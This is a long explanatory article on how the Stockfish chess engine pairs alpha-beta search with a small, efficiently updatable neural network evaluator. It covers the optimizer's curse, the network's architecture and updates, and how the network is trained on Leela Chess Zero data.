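# How Stockfish combines deep alpha-beta search with a small neural evaluator, and why the search does not exploit it

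## How a chess engine chooses a move, and why a learned score might mislead it

Stockfish is a free, open-source chess engine, a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. Volunteers have worked on it since its first release in November 2008, and it is now the strongest engine that runs on ordinary computer processors. Like almost every chess program before it, Stockfish searches through possible moves and replies, and gives a number to each position where the search stops. For nearly twelve years, that number came from rules that programmers wrote and tuned by hand. In August 2020, a small neural network, a function whose weights come from training on examples, began to replace those rules.

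This combination seems risky because a trained network makes mistakes and the search has many chances to find them. Stockfish's developers say the engine can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Because the search keeps the best score it finds, it should tend to favour positions that the network rates too highly. In 2017 DeepMind gave a version of this concern as a reason for its rival chess program, AlphaZero, to search differently. Stockfish nevertheless added a network to its existing search and became much stronger.

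### The score

The evaluator is the function that scores a position without looking ahead. Chess engines usually express the score in centipawns, which *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) describes as approximate hundredths of a pawn. A score of +200 means that White's advantage equals about two extra pawns. The simplest evaluator counts only material, using the values that beginners learn: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. If White has an extra knight and Black an extra pawn, the score is +2 pawns, or +200 centipawns.

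Stockfish's old handcrafted evaluator was a longer version of the same idea. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, describes it as a weighted sum, v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature of the position (such as material, piece mobility, pawn structure or king safety) and each w is its weight, set by people and automatic tuning. A neural network replaces the sum with a far more flexible, nonlinear function. It can pick up on combinations of features that no programmer thought to write down, but it can also make unexpected errors.

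No evaluator of either kind is good enough to play well alone. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) illustrates this with the classic bishop sacrifice on h7. Before the sacrifice, material is level, and White seems to stand a little better at most. But if White gives up the bishop with check and follows with a knight check, every line Black can choose ends in checkmate or in White winning material. A player who looks a few moves ahead finds this quickly, because the positions at the end of these lines are much easier to judge than the position before the sacrifice.

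### Minimax and alpha-beta

The possible continuations form a tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move leads to a new position. Every position the search visits is a node. A ply is one move by one player, so a move and its reply make two plies. Games are far too long to follow to the end, so the search stops at certain nodes, called leaves, and calls the evaluator there.

The last part is a rule, known as the backup, for carrying the scores at the leaves up to the root. Chess programs have traditionally used minimax. With scores from White's point of view, a node where White is to move takes the highest value among the nodes just below it, and a node where Black is to move takes the lowest. This assumes that each side will pick the move that is best for it according to the scores.

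A tree two plies deep is enough to show how the search works. White can play A or B. After A, Black has two replies, and the evaluator scores the resulting positions at 3 and 5 pawns. Black would choose the reply that scores 3, so A is worth 3 to White. The search then turns to B, where the first reply it tries leads to a position scored at 2.

```
White to move: worth 3
|-- A: worth 3
|    |-- first reply:   3
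|    |-- second reply:  5
|-- B: worth 2 or less
     |-- first reply:   2
     |-- other replies: skipped
```

Plain minimax would now go through the rest of Black's replies to B. Black can already hold White to 2 after B, and the remaining replies could only lower that value, while A guarantees White 3. The search can therefore reject B without examining them. Alpha-beta search is minimax with this shortcut. As it moves through the tree, it tracks two numbers: alpha, the value White can already guarantee, and beta, the value to which Black can already hold White. Whenever alpha reaches or passes beta, the remaining moves at that node cannot affect the result, so the search skips them.

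The root gets the same value as it would under full minimax, provided that the search prunes nothing else. *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think* (2025), a paper on algorithms for solving games, explains that a search that starts with alpha at minus infinity and beta at plus infinity computes the root's value exactly, whereas one that starts with a narrower window between them may establish only that the value lies above or below that window. Stockfish also prunes many moves that its rules of thumb suggest are unlikely to be worth the time, and those cuts can change the result.

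McAllester (2020) notes in the lecture slides *What About alpha-beta?* that the smallest possible alpha-beta tree consists of one plan for each player, which helps explain why three leaves are enough in the small tree. White's plan is to play A, and to show that it secures at least 3, the search must look at both of Black's answers. Black's plan is to meet either A or B with the first reply, which holds White to 3 at most. Together, the plans cover only the leaves with scores of 3, 5 and 2. The saving depends on trying good moves first, because a search that began with B would have had nothing to compare it with and would have gone through all of Black's replies to B before reaching A.

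Alpha-beta visits far fewer positions than minimax in a real game position, even in a naive program. Klein ran both methods three plies deep on a position with a checkmate in one move. Minimax visited 46,828 nodes, while alpha-beta found the same mate after 9,050. The minimax count implies roughly 36 moves per ply, and at that rate a six-ply minimax search would visit about two billion positions. Shannon described a minimax chess program in 1950, and according to McAllester, several people then invented alpha-beta independently, including John McCarthy in the late 1950s. Alpha-beta remained the basis of all the leading chess programs until AlphaZero.

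The 3 at the root of the small tree is the score of a single leaf, copied upwards unchanged. The other leaves helped determine which score was copied, but not how large it was. If the evaluator overrates that one position by two pawns, the root score is also two pawns too high.

### The averaging alternative

AlphaZero backs up scores differently. It uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows the tree through repeated visits. Each visit starts at the root and favours moves that the search has rarely tried, that the network predicts are good, or that have done well on earlier visits. When the search reaches a new position, the network scores it from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The value of a move is the average of the scores found below it, and AlphaZero finally plays the move with the most visits. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that volunteers built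 on AlphaZero's design, averages in the same way. If such a search had visited the positions below move A ten times, eight times through the reply with a score of 3 and twice through the reply with a score of 5, it would value A at 3.4. As the visits concentrate on Black's better reply, the average falls towards the minimax value of 3, but no single leaf ever determines A's value. AlphaZero's network was also large and slow. Silver and colleagues report a speed of 80 thousand positions a second, against 70 million for the Stockfish of the day.

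### Why the highest score tends to be too high

Anyone who chooses the highest of many imperfect scores will tend to choose one that is too high, even when the scores are unbiased. Suppose that ten moves are each truly worth 0, and that an evaluator misjudges every one by exactly one pawn, up or down with equal chance and independently of the rest. The errors are zero on average, but the highest score will be +1 unless all ten errors point down, which happens once in 1,024 cases. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. The option that looks best is worth less, on average, than its estimate, because an error in its favour is part of why it looks best.

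In that example the curse leads to disappointment but not to a worse move, since all ten moves are equally good. If there were an eleventh move, truly worth half a pawn and correctly scored at +0.5, the player would pass it over 1,023 times in 1,024 for a worse move scored at +1. This mistake becomes more likely with more candidate moves and less likely with a better evaluator.

Goodhart's law is a broader and looser idea than the optimizer's curse. The usual statement is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The optimizer's curse needs only random error and a choice among many options, while Goodhart's law also covers cases where pursuing the measure leads to new situations in which it no longer tracks the real goal. For example, an evaluator may predict results very well in positions from ordinary games. A search for high scores will also find positions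 that rarely arise in such games, where the evaluator's record is much weaker evidence of its accuracy.

A search can exploit its own evaluator by choosing a bad move because it leads to positions that the evaluator overrates. Programmers have known about a simple case since the early days of computer chess. It can occur when the evaluator counts only material and the search always stops at the same depth. If the last ply is White's queen capturing a protected knight, the leaf scores +3 because White is a knight ahead. One ply later Black takes the queen, and the score is −6. A fixed-depth search favors moves that lead to such leaves because the leaves score well. The solution, which Klein traces to Shannon's 1950 paper, is to evaluate only quiet positions, those with no capture or other tactic pending. An engine reaches them with a quiescence search, a short extra search that follows captures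 until the position is quiet.

That cure works because the error has a known pattern, but nobody can list a neural network's errors in advance. Silver and colleagues, who developed AlphaZero, argued that a neural network may introduce "spurious approximation errors", and that averaging tends to cancel these errors while minimax passes the largest of them up to the root. They offered this to explain why their own method worked, but they did not test it by running AlphaZero's network inside an alpha-beta search.

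Earlier results seemed to support the view that minimax makes a network's errors more harmful. Programmers had been putting learned evaluators into alpha-beta engines since the 1990s, and the same paper reviews how they did. NeuroChess won 13% of its games against GnuChess, a conventional program, searching only two plies deep. KnightCap played at the level of a human master, Giraffe at about that of an international master, and DeepChess at that of a strong grandmaster. The best engines with handcrafted evaluators, however, were well beyond any human. The paper also mentions that handcrafted evaluators were faster, which could explain the gap too. An alpha-beta engine with a slow evaluator examines fewer positions, so it searches less deeply and would lose games even if minimax did not make the network's errors more harmful. The results up to 2017 could not separate the two explanations,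 because that would take a network fast enough for alpha-beta.

### Elo, and the events from 2017 to 2026

Claims about engine strength come in Elo points. On the Elo scale only differences between ratings mean anything. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the first player's expected score per game, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.50. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The formula can also turn a match result into a rating difference. When Stockfish's developers announced their first network in August 2020, they published a test of 60,000 fast games between a version of the engine with the network and one with the handcrafted evaluator. The version with the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264,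 for a score of 63.0%, which corresponds to a lead of 92.8 points.

Tang and colleagues cite estimated ratings of 2747 for the original Stockfish and 3692 for Stockfish 18. With a gap of 945 points, the original could expect to score less than half a point in a 100-game match against Stockfish 18.

Draws compress the rating scale between strong engines. Two engines that draw nearly every game will each score close to 50%, even if one is clearly better. In a second test from August 2020, with twice the thinking time and eight processor threads instead of one, the share of draws rose from 45% to 61% and the network's lead fell slightly to 89.5 points. This is why the Stockfish team now also reports a figure based on pairs of games in which the two engines play the same opening once from each side.

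The main events run as follows.

- December 2017: DeepMind published the AlphaZero preprint. AlphaZero had taught itself chess by playing against itself, and it beat Stockfish 8 in a match of 100 games without losing one.

- 2018: Leela Chess Zero appeared in January. In the same year Yu Nasu, a Japanese programmer, invented the efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE, for computer shogi (Japanese chess), where the leading programs also used alpha-beta search. An NNUE is a small network whose first layer the engine adjusts after each move and does not recompute, which makes it fast enough for that kind of search.

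- Spring 2020: Leela Chess Zero beat Stockfish, still with its handcrafted evaluator, in the final of an engine championship run by the website Chess.com, as the site reported in *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020).

- 6 August 2020: NNUE entered Stockfish's code, at first as an option that users had to switch on. The search was still alpha-beta.

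- Early 2026: Stockfish 18 came out. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 46 Elo over Stockfish 17.

- January to April 2026: Stockfish won Season 29 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the most closely followed of the engine tournaments, beating a newcomer named Reckless by 59 to 41 in the final. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, this was its twelfth season title in a row. The first of the twelve, in the summer of 2020, came just before the switch to NNUE, so the network cannot take credit for the whole run.

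- 5 September 2026: Stockfish 19 came out, a date that the code record in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) confirms. Against Stockfish 18, Stockfish's developers report a gain of up to 44 Elo, and more than three game pairs won for every one lost.

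## The network and how it is updated after each move

Nasu's NNUE design, created for shogi, suits engines that, like Stockfish, follow one line of play to its end, then step back a move or two and try the next. Such an engine scores many nearly identical positions in a row, which takes little computation with an NNUE, as Lombardo explains in *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks* (2024).

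In 2019 Hisayori Noda, another Japanese programmer, put the design into Stockfish 10 as a proof of concept, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*. The same year Motohiro Isozaki, the author of a leading shogi engine, predicted that it would make Stockfish about 100 Elo points stronger. In August 2020 the developers measured a gain of 92.8 Elo, even though the network roughly halved the engine's speed.

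### The inputs

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes a new list of numbers to the next layer. In the 2020 network, each input is 1 when the player's own king is on one particular square and a particular type of piece is on another, and 0 otherwise.

Each input represents one combination of the king's square, another piece's type and that piece's square. The king has 64 possible squares, and the other pieces come in ten types (own and enemy pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens), each with 64 possible squares, which makes 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs. Another 64 are left over from the shogi version and have no use in chess, bringing the total to 41,024. At most 30 inputs are 1 at any time, one for each piece on the board other than the kings.

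Every input includes the king's square, so the network can value the same piece differently depending on where the king is. For example, an enemy queen on h4 can count for more when the king is on g1 than on b1. Each position has two lists of inputs, one for each king. For Black's list, the engine turns the board around and swaps "own" and "enemy" so that the same weights work for both players.

Both lists omit some facts about the position, including castling rights, the right to capture en passant and much of what decides whether a game is drawn, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*. Two positions that differ only in whether White may still castle therefore get the same output from the network. The search follows the full rules and has to account for the missing facts.

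### From the inputs to a score

Ronald de Man, who ported the network to another engine, set out its exact arithmetic in a forum post that Chessprogramming wiki reproduces. In slightly simplified notation:

```
a     = b + the columns of W whose inputs are 1     256 numbers per king
x     = clamp(a of side to move, a of other side)   512 numbers
h     = clamp((W1·x + b1) / 64)                     32 numbers
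g     = clamp((W2·h + b2) / 64)                     32 numbers
score = (w3·g + b3) / 16                            1 number
```

W is a table of weights with 41,024 columns, one for each input, and 256 numbers in each column. Each input is either 0 or 1, so the first layer only adds up the columns for the pieces on the board. The result, a, is the accumulator, which has one half for each king. The network learns the constants b, b1, b2 and b3 along with its weights.

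The clamp replaces any number below 0 with 0 and any number above 127 with 127, so entries of −40, 55 and 300 become 0, 55 and 127. Without this step, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, much like the handcrafted evaluator but with more terms. The clamp lets the effect of a piece depend on the other pieces. For example, if an entry is 100 and two attacking pieces would each add 40 to it, the first raises the clamped value by 27 and the second adds nothing.

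All the weights are integers. First-layer weights are stored in 16 bits, and later-layer weights in 8 bits, which limits the later ones to the range from −128 to 127. The division by 64 rescales the sums, so a stored weight of 64 acts as a weight of 1. Small integers are fast because modern processors have vector instructions that work on many of them at once. A 256-bit register, for example, holds 32 8-bit numbers. Integer addition is also exact, so the engine can add and subtract columns millions of times without accumulating the rounding errors that floating-point arithmetic would introduce.

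Stockfish adjusted the network's output by adding a small bonus for the side to move and shrinking the score towards zero as the game approached a draw under the fifty-move rule.

### Updating the accumulator

Suppose that White opens the game by moving a knight from g1 to f3. In the half of the accumulator that belongs to White's king, the input for an own knight on g1 goes from 1 to 0, and the input for an own knight on f3 goes from 0 to 1. The engine subtracts the first column and adds the second. It does the same in Black's half, where the piece is an enemy knight. (The 2020 version rotated the board by 180 degrees for Black, another leftover from shogi, so in Black's half this knight goes from b8 to c6.)

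Each column has 256 numbers, so the move takes 2 × 256 = 512 additions and subtractions in each half, or 1,024 altogether. Rebuilding both halves from the 30 pieces would take 30 × 256 × 2 = 15,360. A capture also subtracts the captured piece's column from each half, which brings the total to 1,536. When the search takes a move back, it reverses these additions and subtractions.

King moves are the exception because every input in White's half includes the square of White's king. When that king moves, all the active inputs in that half change at once, and the engine has to rebuild the half, which takes up to 7,680 additions. In the 2020 design, Black's half has no input for White's king, so it changes only if the king makes a capture or castles, which also moves a rook.

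The later layers have no such shortcut, because a change in a few entries of x can change every number in h. The engine has to recompute these layers for each new score, so they have to be small. They need 512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440 multiplications. The first layer has 10,502,144 weights, but the engine uses very few of them after any given move.

In August 2023, Stockfish's developers measured the value of the incremental updates by switching them off in the current development version, so that the engine had to rebuild the accumulator each time. Speed fell from 1,287,575 positions a second to 696,064, a loss of 46%. In games with 60 seconds for each side plus 0.6 seconds a move, the slower version was 67.55 ± 9.5 Elo weaker, so the normal version would score about 60% against it. The network and its scores stayed the same, so the whole Elo loss comes from searching fewer positions.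 The 2023 network was much wider than the first one, however, so the test does not show what the updates were worth in 2020.

### Why Stockfish does not use a graphics card

Most large neural networks run on graphics cards, which carry out thousands of multiplications at once. Leela Chess Zero runs its deep network this way. cp4space puts Leela's speed at 40,000 positions a second, compared with 50 million for Stockfish with its first network and 100 million for Stockfish before it had a network.

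The problem for an alpha-beta engine is the delay before the graphics card starts calculating. The processor has to send the position, launch the calculation and wait for the answer, and the launch alone typically takes several microseconds. In the 2023 measurement, Stockfish spent an average of 0.8 microseconds on a position, including everything else the search does there. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a graphics card is not practical for such a small network because the card would be idle most of the time.

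Engines can spread this delay over many positions by sending them together, but alpha-beta search is badly suited to that because the score of one position often determines which position to search next. In the small tree of the previous section, the score of 2 for the first reply to B made all the other replies irrelevant. An engine that had sent every reply to the graphics card in one batch would have computed scores it did not need. A search like AlphaZero's loses less by batching. It can start several visits before the first score comes back, since each score only enters an average.

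### From the first network to Stockfish 19

Within days of adopting the network, the developers made Stockfish a hybrid that called the network when material was fairly even and the handcrafted evaluator when one side was well ahead. A crude score is often good enough when one side is a rook up. The Chessprogramming wiki reports that the change made the engine up to 10% faster and gained about 20 Elo.

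The network itself then grew, mostly in its first layer.

| Version | Inputs per side | First-layer outputs per side | Second-layer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 41,024 | 256 | 32 |
| Stockfish 14 (July 2021) | 45,056 | 520 | 16 |
| August 2021 | 22,528 | 1,024 | 8 |
| Main network, 2025 | 22,528 | 3,072 | 16 |

Stockfish 14 added the kings to the list of pieces, giving the network 45,056 inputs, according to Chessprogramming wiki. A month later the developers halved that number by mirroring the board whenever the king stood on the left side, so that a king on b1 and a king on g1 share their weights. They also doubled the width of the first layer, which was probably possible because the code that updates it had become so fast, according to their notes, copied in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005* (2021). To save time elsewhere, they cut the second layer from 16 outputs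 to 8 and were surprised at how little this weakened the engine.

By 2025, according to Stockfish's source code, the main network had 3,072 outputs per side in its first layer. The knight move from g1 to f3 would require 12,288 additions and subtractions, twelve times as many as in 2020. The later layers also came in eight versions, and the engine picked one based on the number of pieces on the board. The second layer's sixteenth output skipped the remaining layers and went straight into the score.

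Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first release without the handcrafted evaluator. A second, much smaller network took over its role in lopsided positions. The new network's first layer had only 128 outputs per side. From then on, every score the engine computed for a position came from a network.

In November 2025 the developers added threat inputs to the main network in SFNNv10, the tenth version of the architecture. Each threat input represents a pair of pieces in which the first attacks the square of the second. Until then each input encoded one piece's position relative to a king, and the network's few later layers had to compute which pieces attack which. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) credits three other engines, Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess, with earlier versions of the idea, and describes more than half a year of work on it.

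These inputs make updates take more computation. Taken literally, the definition gives eight changes for the knight's move to f3, on top of the two for the knight itself. Two pairs disappear because the knight no longer protects the pawn on e2 and the rook on h1 no longer protects the knight. Six appear because the knight now protects two pawns and reaches its own king, two pawns protect the knight, and the rook's line to the bishop on f1 is open. The engine therefore processes ten columns in each half instead of two.

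De Man wrote in TalkChess' *Stockfish TI is coming* (2025) that, as he understood it, the new inputs slow the engine down but make its scores more accurate, so the engine needs enough thinking time to benefit from them. The test results fit this. SFNNv10 beat its predecessor by about 2 Elo in the fastest games, 4 in slower ones and 7 in the slowest. These figures are rough because the developers stop each test once the result is clear.

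Several versions in 2026 then reduced the computation required. SFNNv11 dropped the pairs in which a piece attacks a king. This saved 13 MB and about 0.8 column updates per move without measurably weakening the engine's play, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026). SFNNv13 doubled the second layer from 16 outputs to 32. The accumulator had become much smaller since threat inputs were introduced, which freed enough time for the larger layer, according to Stockfish's *Releases* (2026). SFNNv14 added inputs for pawns that block each other, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (2026) records. SFNNv16, the version in Stockfish 19, has inputs for pairs of pawns and omits threat inputs that Stockfish's developers found redundant.

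Stockfish 19 also dropped the small network. Its removal in May 2026 directly tested speed against accuracy. The developer who proposed it measured a 2.5% slowdown, since the main network now had to score the lopsided positions too. In the tests, the engine lost about 3 Elo in fast games and about 0.5 Elo in very slow ones. Strictly speaking, the change failed both tests, which were meant to show that it did no harm.

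Under an older rule of thumb from Stockfish's developers, a 2.5% slowdown loses about 5 Elo in fast games and 3.6 in slower ones. The actual losses were smaller. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026), the developer concludes that the small network's less accurate scores had been weakening the engine, and that removing them made up for part of the lost speed. The other benefit was convenience, since the project no longer had to train and maintain two kinds of network.

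### In what sense the network is small

The network needs little calculation for each score, although it took up some 100 MB of memory in August 2026, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260801-0446* (2026). The 2020 network had about 10.5 million weights, but even a complete rebuild for a position with all the pieces on the board used fewer than 33,000 of them, or about 0.3%. The network resembles a very large reference table followed by a short calculation. Enlarging the table adds little time because each position needs only a few of its columns.

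The developers have to weigh each gain in accuracy against any loss of speed, and the decision can be close, as it was for a new network in August 2026. A change in the training method left fewer zeros among the numbers that the first layer passes on. The engine skips multiplications by zero, so the new network was slower. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) reports that the new version was ahead by nearly 4 Elo when both versions could search the same number of positions. In fast games against the clock it was slightly behind, but in the slowest games it was ahead by almost 2 Elo, and the developers adopted it.

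### Whether smallness protects against exploitation

The ablation shows that reducing the computation needed for each update makes the engine faster, and that the added speed makes it stronger. A small network might also help by making fewer of the isolated errors that a search for high scores would find. This is a conjecture, but a plausible one. A network with only a few dozen units after its first layer has limited room to memorise exceptions. A quiet move changes few of the columns in the accumulator, so the positions after two different quiet moves share most of their inputs, and probably much of their error. If the evaluator overrates ten sibling positions by the same half pawn, their order does not change and the search still picks the right move.

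The design does not guarantee any of this. Each input to the last layer of the 2020 network can be as high as 127 and each weight as large as 128, so the 32 products can add up to 520,192. Dividing by 16 gives a score of 32,512 in the engine's internal units, or well over a hundred pawns, so the arithmetic does not rule out a gross error. The network is also not smooth around king moves. Moving a king from g1 to h1 replaces every column in its half with one learned largely from different positions.

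The available evidence points mildly against the idea. The small second network was far simpler than the main one, and the developers found it unreliable. One test game from May 2026 contained a fortress, a position that the weaker side can hold despite being well behind in material. The version with two networks misjudged it. The material gap was so large that every position in the search went to the small network, which apparently did not recognise the fortress. This is only one game, and the small network also lacked the newer threat inputs, so its size may not have been the cause.

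*Sable*, a hobby project with a 30 KB network, suggests that inputs can matter more than size. With the usual inputs, one for each type of piece on each square, the network played 165 Elo worse than the handcrafted evaluator it was meant to replace. Making the hidden layer eight times as wide did not solve the problem, but better inputs did. The developer also found that fitting the training scores more closely did not necessarily improve play. This could be because a few bad errors matter more to a search than the average error, although other explanations are possible.

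Stockfish's development history cannot settle the question. Its developers widened the network's first layer twelvefold and later narrowed it, and the engine became stronger in both periods, but the inputs, training data and search were changing too. Match results also do not distinguish between a network that is more accurate on average and one that makes fewer extreme errors. A direct test would be to train networks of several sizes on the same positions, run each in the same search for the same number of nodes, and count how often a much deeper search shows that the chosen move relied on a position the network had badly overrated.

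## How the network is trained for positions the search will reach

A network tends to be accurate on positions that resemble its training data, so the choice of data largely determines which errors the search can find. Stockfish's developers collect billions of positions and label each with the number they want the network to produce. A program called the trainer then adjusts the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to the labels. Ideally, the label would be the result with perfect play, but nobody knows that for most positions. The developers instead use the score that an existing engine gives the position and the result of the game it came from.

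### The target and the loss

Before comparing scores, the trainer converts each one into an expected result between 0 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win), using the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). It has to divide the score by a constant first. A reply to Alcides in *Sigmoid scale in neural network training question* explains that without this division, even a lead of 10 centipawns would come out as a near-certain win.

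According to the same reply, Stockfish used to divide scores by 410. With that divisor, a score of 0 becomes 0.50 and 200 becomes 0.62, while 2,000 becomes 0.992 and 2,200 becomes 0.995. A difference of 200 therefore changes the result a lot in a level position and hardly at all in a won one. This suits an engine, which must identify winning positions but seldom needs to measure how large the advantage is.

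In 2022 the developers switched to a formula based on the chances of winning and losing, which they considered more accurate, according to Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-3c0054ea9860.nnu*. In the trainer's code it amounts to this:

```
W = σ((s − m) / c)       chance of winning
L = σ((−s − m) / c)      chance of losing
p = (1 + W − L) / 2      expected result
```

Here s is the score, and m and c are constants that the developers tune. The expected result is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. The trainer applies the formula to the existing engine's score, which gives p, and to the network's own score, which gives q. It then computes a target and a loss, which measures how far the network is from the target:

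```
t    = λp + (1 − λ)r
loss = |t − q|^k
```

The game's result r is 1, ½ or 0. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the engine's score counts relative to the result, and the exponent k is 2 or a little more.

Suppose that a position comes from a drawn game, that the existing engine scored it at +200, and that the network scores it at +400. With λ = 0.75, k = 2 and round constants chosen for the example (m = 300 and c = 400), the calculation runs as follows:

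```
engine's score:   W = 0.438   L = 0.223   p = 0.608
network's score:  W = 0.562   L = 0.148   q = 0.707
target:           t = 0.75 × 0.608 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.581
loss:             (0.581 − 0.707)² = 0.016
```

The draw lowers the target below the engine's own estimate. The trainer then adjusts the weights to lower the network's score for this position, which also lowers the scores of most positions with similar inputs. By default, the trainer processes positions in batches of 16,384, with 100 million positions per round for 800 rounds, or 80 billion examples in all.

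The network learns only from the engine's score when λ is 1 and only from the game's result when λ is 0. In several training runs between 2022 and 2024, the developers lowered λ steadily from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.7. Training on an engine's score passes the engine's misjudgements on to the new network. A game's result does not depend directly on any evaluator, but it is noisy because a player can lose a good position through a later blunder.

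Game results seem to matter most when an engine learns from itself. In a 2021 reply to Apostol in *NNUE training set generation*, the programmer Connor McMonigle says that if each network learns only from the previous network's scores, training becomes unstable after a few generations. Mixing in results from self-play games makes many more generations possible. But these results are an imperfect check, because both sides in a self-play game have the same blind spots.

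The exponent k controls how much large errors count. An error four times as large adds 16 times as much to the loss when k is 2, and 32 times as much when k is 2.5. Gobbato, in *Choice of loss function to train a neural network evaluation*, tried both in another engine and found a difference of only about 2 Elo, though one might expect the higher exponent to help a search that picks out large errors.

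In January 2024 the developers also made the loss 10% larger whenever the network's expected result was above the target (Xu, 2024, *Dev Builds » 20240108-1734*). This seems to be an indirect remedy for the optimizer's curse, because the trainer scores each position from the viewpoint of the side to move. The extra loss does not apply when the network underrates a position for that side, which means overrating it for the opponent, who chose to enter it. The new network gained about 1 Elo in fast games and 2 in slower ones, but it was also trained on three more months of data, so the effect of the penalty alone is unknown.

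A low loss does not guarantee a strong engine. In *Pytorch NNUE training* (November 2020), Linscott described his work on a new trainer. With one value of the sigmoid's constant, the best Stockfish network of the time had a worse loss than it should have had, and he concluded that the loss was correlated with Elo but did not represent it well. Stockfish therefore adopts a new network only after it performs well in games.

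### Where the scores come from

The first networks learned from Stockfish's own searches. According to the project's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, the engine played games against itself, and a generator program recorded the positions and their scores from searches of moderate depth. These scores are usually better than the evaluator's own because a search also looks at the moves that follow. A network that learns to predict them can account for some of what the old evaluator missed, without searching.

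Labels from deeper searches did not produce a better network in Linscott's experiments, although they should be more accurate. He trained a network from scratch on a billion positions from depth-20 games, and it was far weaker than those he had trained on depth-5 data. He suspected that depth 20 was too deep for the network to learn from. A 20-ply search may find a combination that cannot be recognized from the placement of the pieces, and the network cannot look ahead to find it. The depth-5 set also had about twice as many positions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

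In June 2021 the developers began using self-play data that Leela Chess Zero's volunteers had published under an open licence. In *The importance of open data* (2021), the Leela Chess Zero project welcomed this use. The gain was small at first. JWmer (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724*, reports 3.6 ± 3.3 Elo in fast games and 2.7 ± 2.4 in slower ones.

Stockfish's developers say they trained the network for Stockfish 14, released the next month, on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions more evaluated by Stockfish. McMonigle says Leela supplied most of the labels. Leela's share then kept growing. For Stockfish 18, the developers had more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela to train on. For Stockfish 19, they used hundreds of billions, all rescored by a strong Leela network, according to Stockfish's announcement.

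Rescoring makes the labels consistent. Leela's volunteers had produced the data over several years with networks of different sizes, so two similar positions could have quite different labels because they came from different networks. Rescoring also keeps the slow computation out of the game, because a large network that needs a graphics card scores each position once, in advance. The small network learns to approximate those scores and runs fast enough for alpha-beta search. Stockfish 19 also introduced quantization-aware training, in which the trainer simulates rounding the weights to small integers, so that the loss includes the errors that rounding causes.

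The network can learn Leela's mistakes along with its knowledge. Users repeatedly reported that Stockfish misplayed endgames because of wrong scores, and the developers thought Leela's own weakness in endgames might be the cause. Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-b1e55edbea57.nnue* describes how they responded by skipping more of the training positions whose scores were unlikely to match the game results. The retrained network was 6.2 ± 4.2 Elo stronger when each version searched 25,000 nodes per move, although a new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, may account for part of the gain.

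The developers have also labeled training data with endgame tablebases, which hold the exact result of every position with very few pieces. Only the positions in these tablebases can have labels based on perfect play. Xu (2022), in *Dev Builds » 20221221-0614*, describes how the developers rescored two months of Leela data with complete tablebases for up to six pieces and about 600 GB of tables for seven.

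### Averaging enters through the labels

Stockfish's search has never averaged scores, but since 2021 its network has been trained largely on data from Leela, an engine whose search does. Leela's networks learned from games that this search played against itself, so averaging influences even the scores they produce without search. If averaging cancels errors, as Silver and colleagues argued, Stockfish may have gained some of the benefit through better training labels.

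Recent versions of Stockfish show that a maximising search can work very well with an evaluator whose teacher used averaging, but they don't establish whether the same engine would be as strong without any averaging in its training.

The early networks are better evidence of whether a learned evaluator needs averaged labels to succeed in an alpha-beta engine. Their labels came from alpha-beta searches, and they still made Stockfish much stronger. Switching to Leela's data ten months later immediately added only a few Elo points. Averaged labels were evidently not necessary, although they may well have helped the evaluator improve since.

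Better labels also cannot remove the errors that the small network makes in reproducing them, and no averaging takes place after that.

### Leaving out checks and captures

Stockfish's quiescence search plays out captures before the network evaluates a position, so the network does not need to predict whether an attacked rook will be lost. Such positions are also poor training examples, because their labels depend mainly on whether the capture works, and a slightly different arrangement of the same pieces may have a completely different label.

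The first trainer dealt with this by running a quiescence search from every position in the data and training on the position where the search ended, which is the one the evaluator would have to score in a game. Linscott and his colleagues tried a simpler rule, skipping positions where the recorded best move was a capture, and it also seemed to work well. In 2024, Kelsey asked other programmers for advice in *Best practices for NNUE training data generation?*, and one recommended leaving out those positions and any in which the side to move is in check.

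In December 2022, Stockfish's developers made their filter stricter. They ran a six-ply search on about half of their main dataset and removed every position in which either of the two best moves was a capture. They also added about 9.5 billion new positions from Leela, and the new network gained 4.7 ± 3.1 Elo at 25,000 nodes per move.

The next network makes the two changes easier to separate, because the developers added no data. According to Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-60fa44e376d9.nnue*, they extended the filter to nearly all of the older data, dropped what they had not filtered, and skipped the first 28 plies of every game. The gain was 5.1 ± 1.5 Elo. This shows that an engine can improve when its network trains on fewer kinds of position, though the gain does not come from the capture filter alone, since the developers also removed the early plies and gave the network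 more training.

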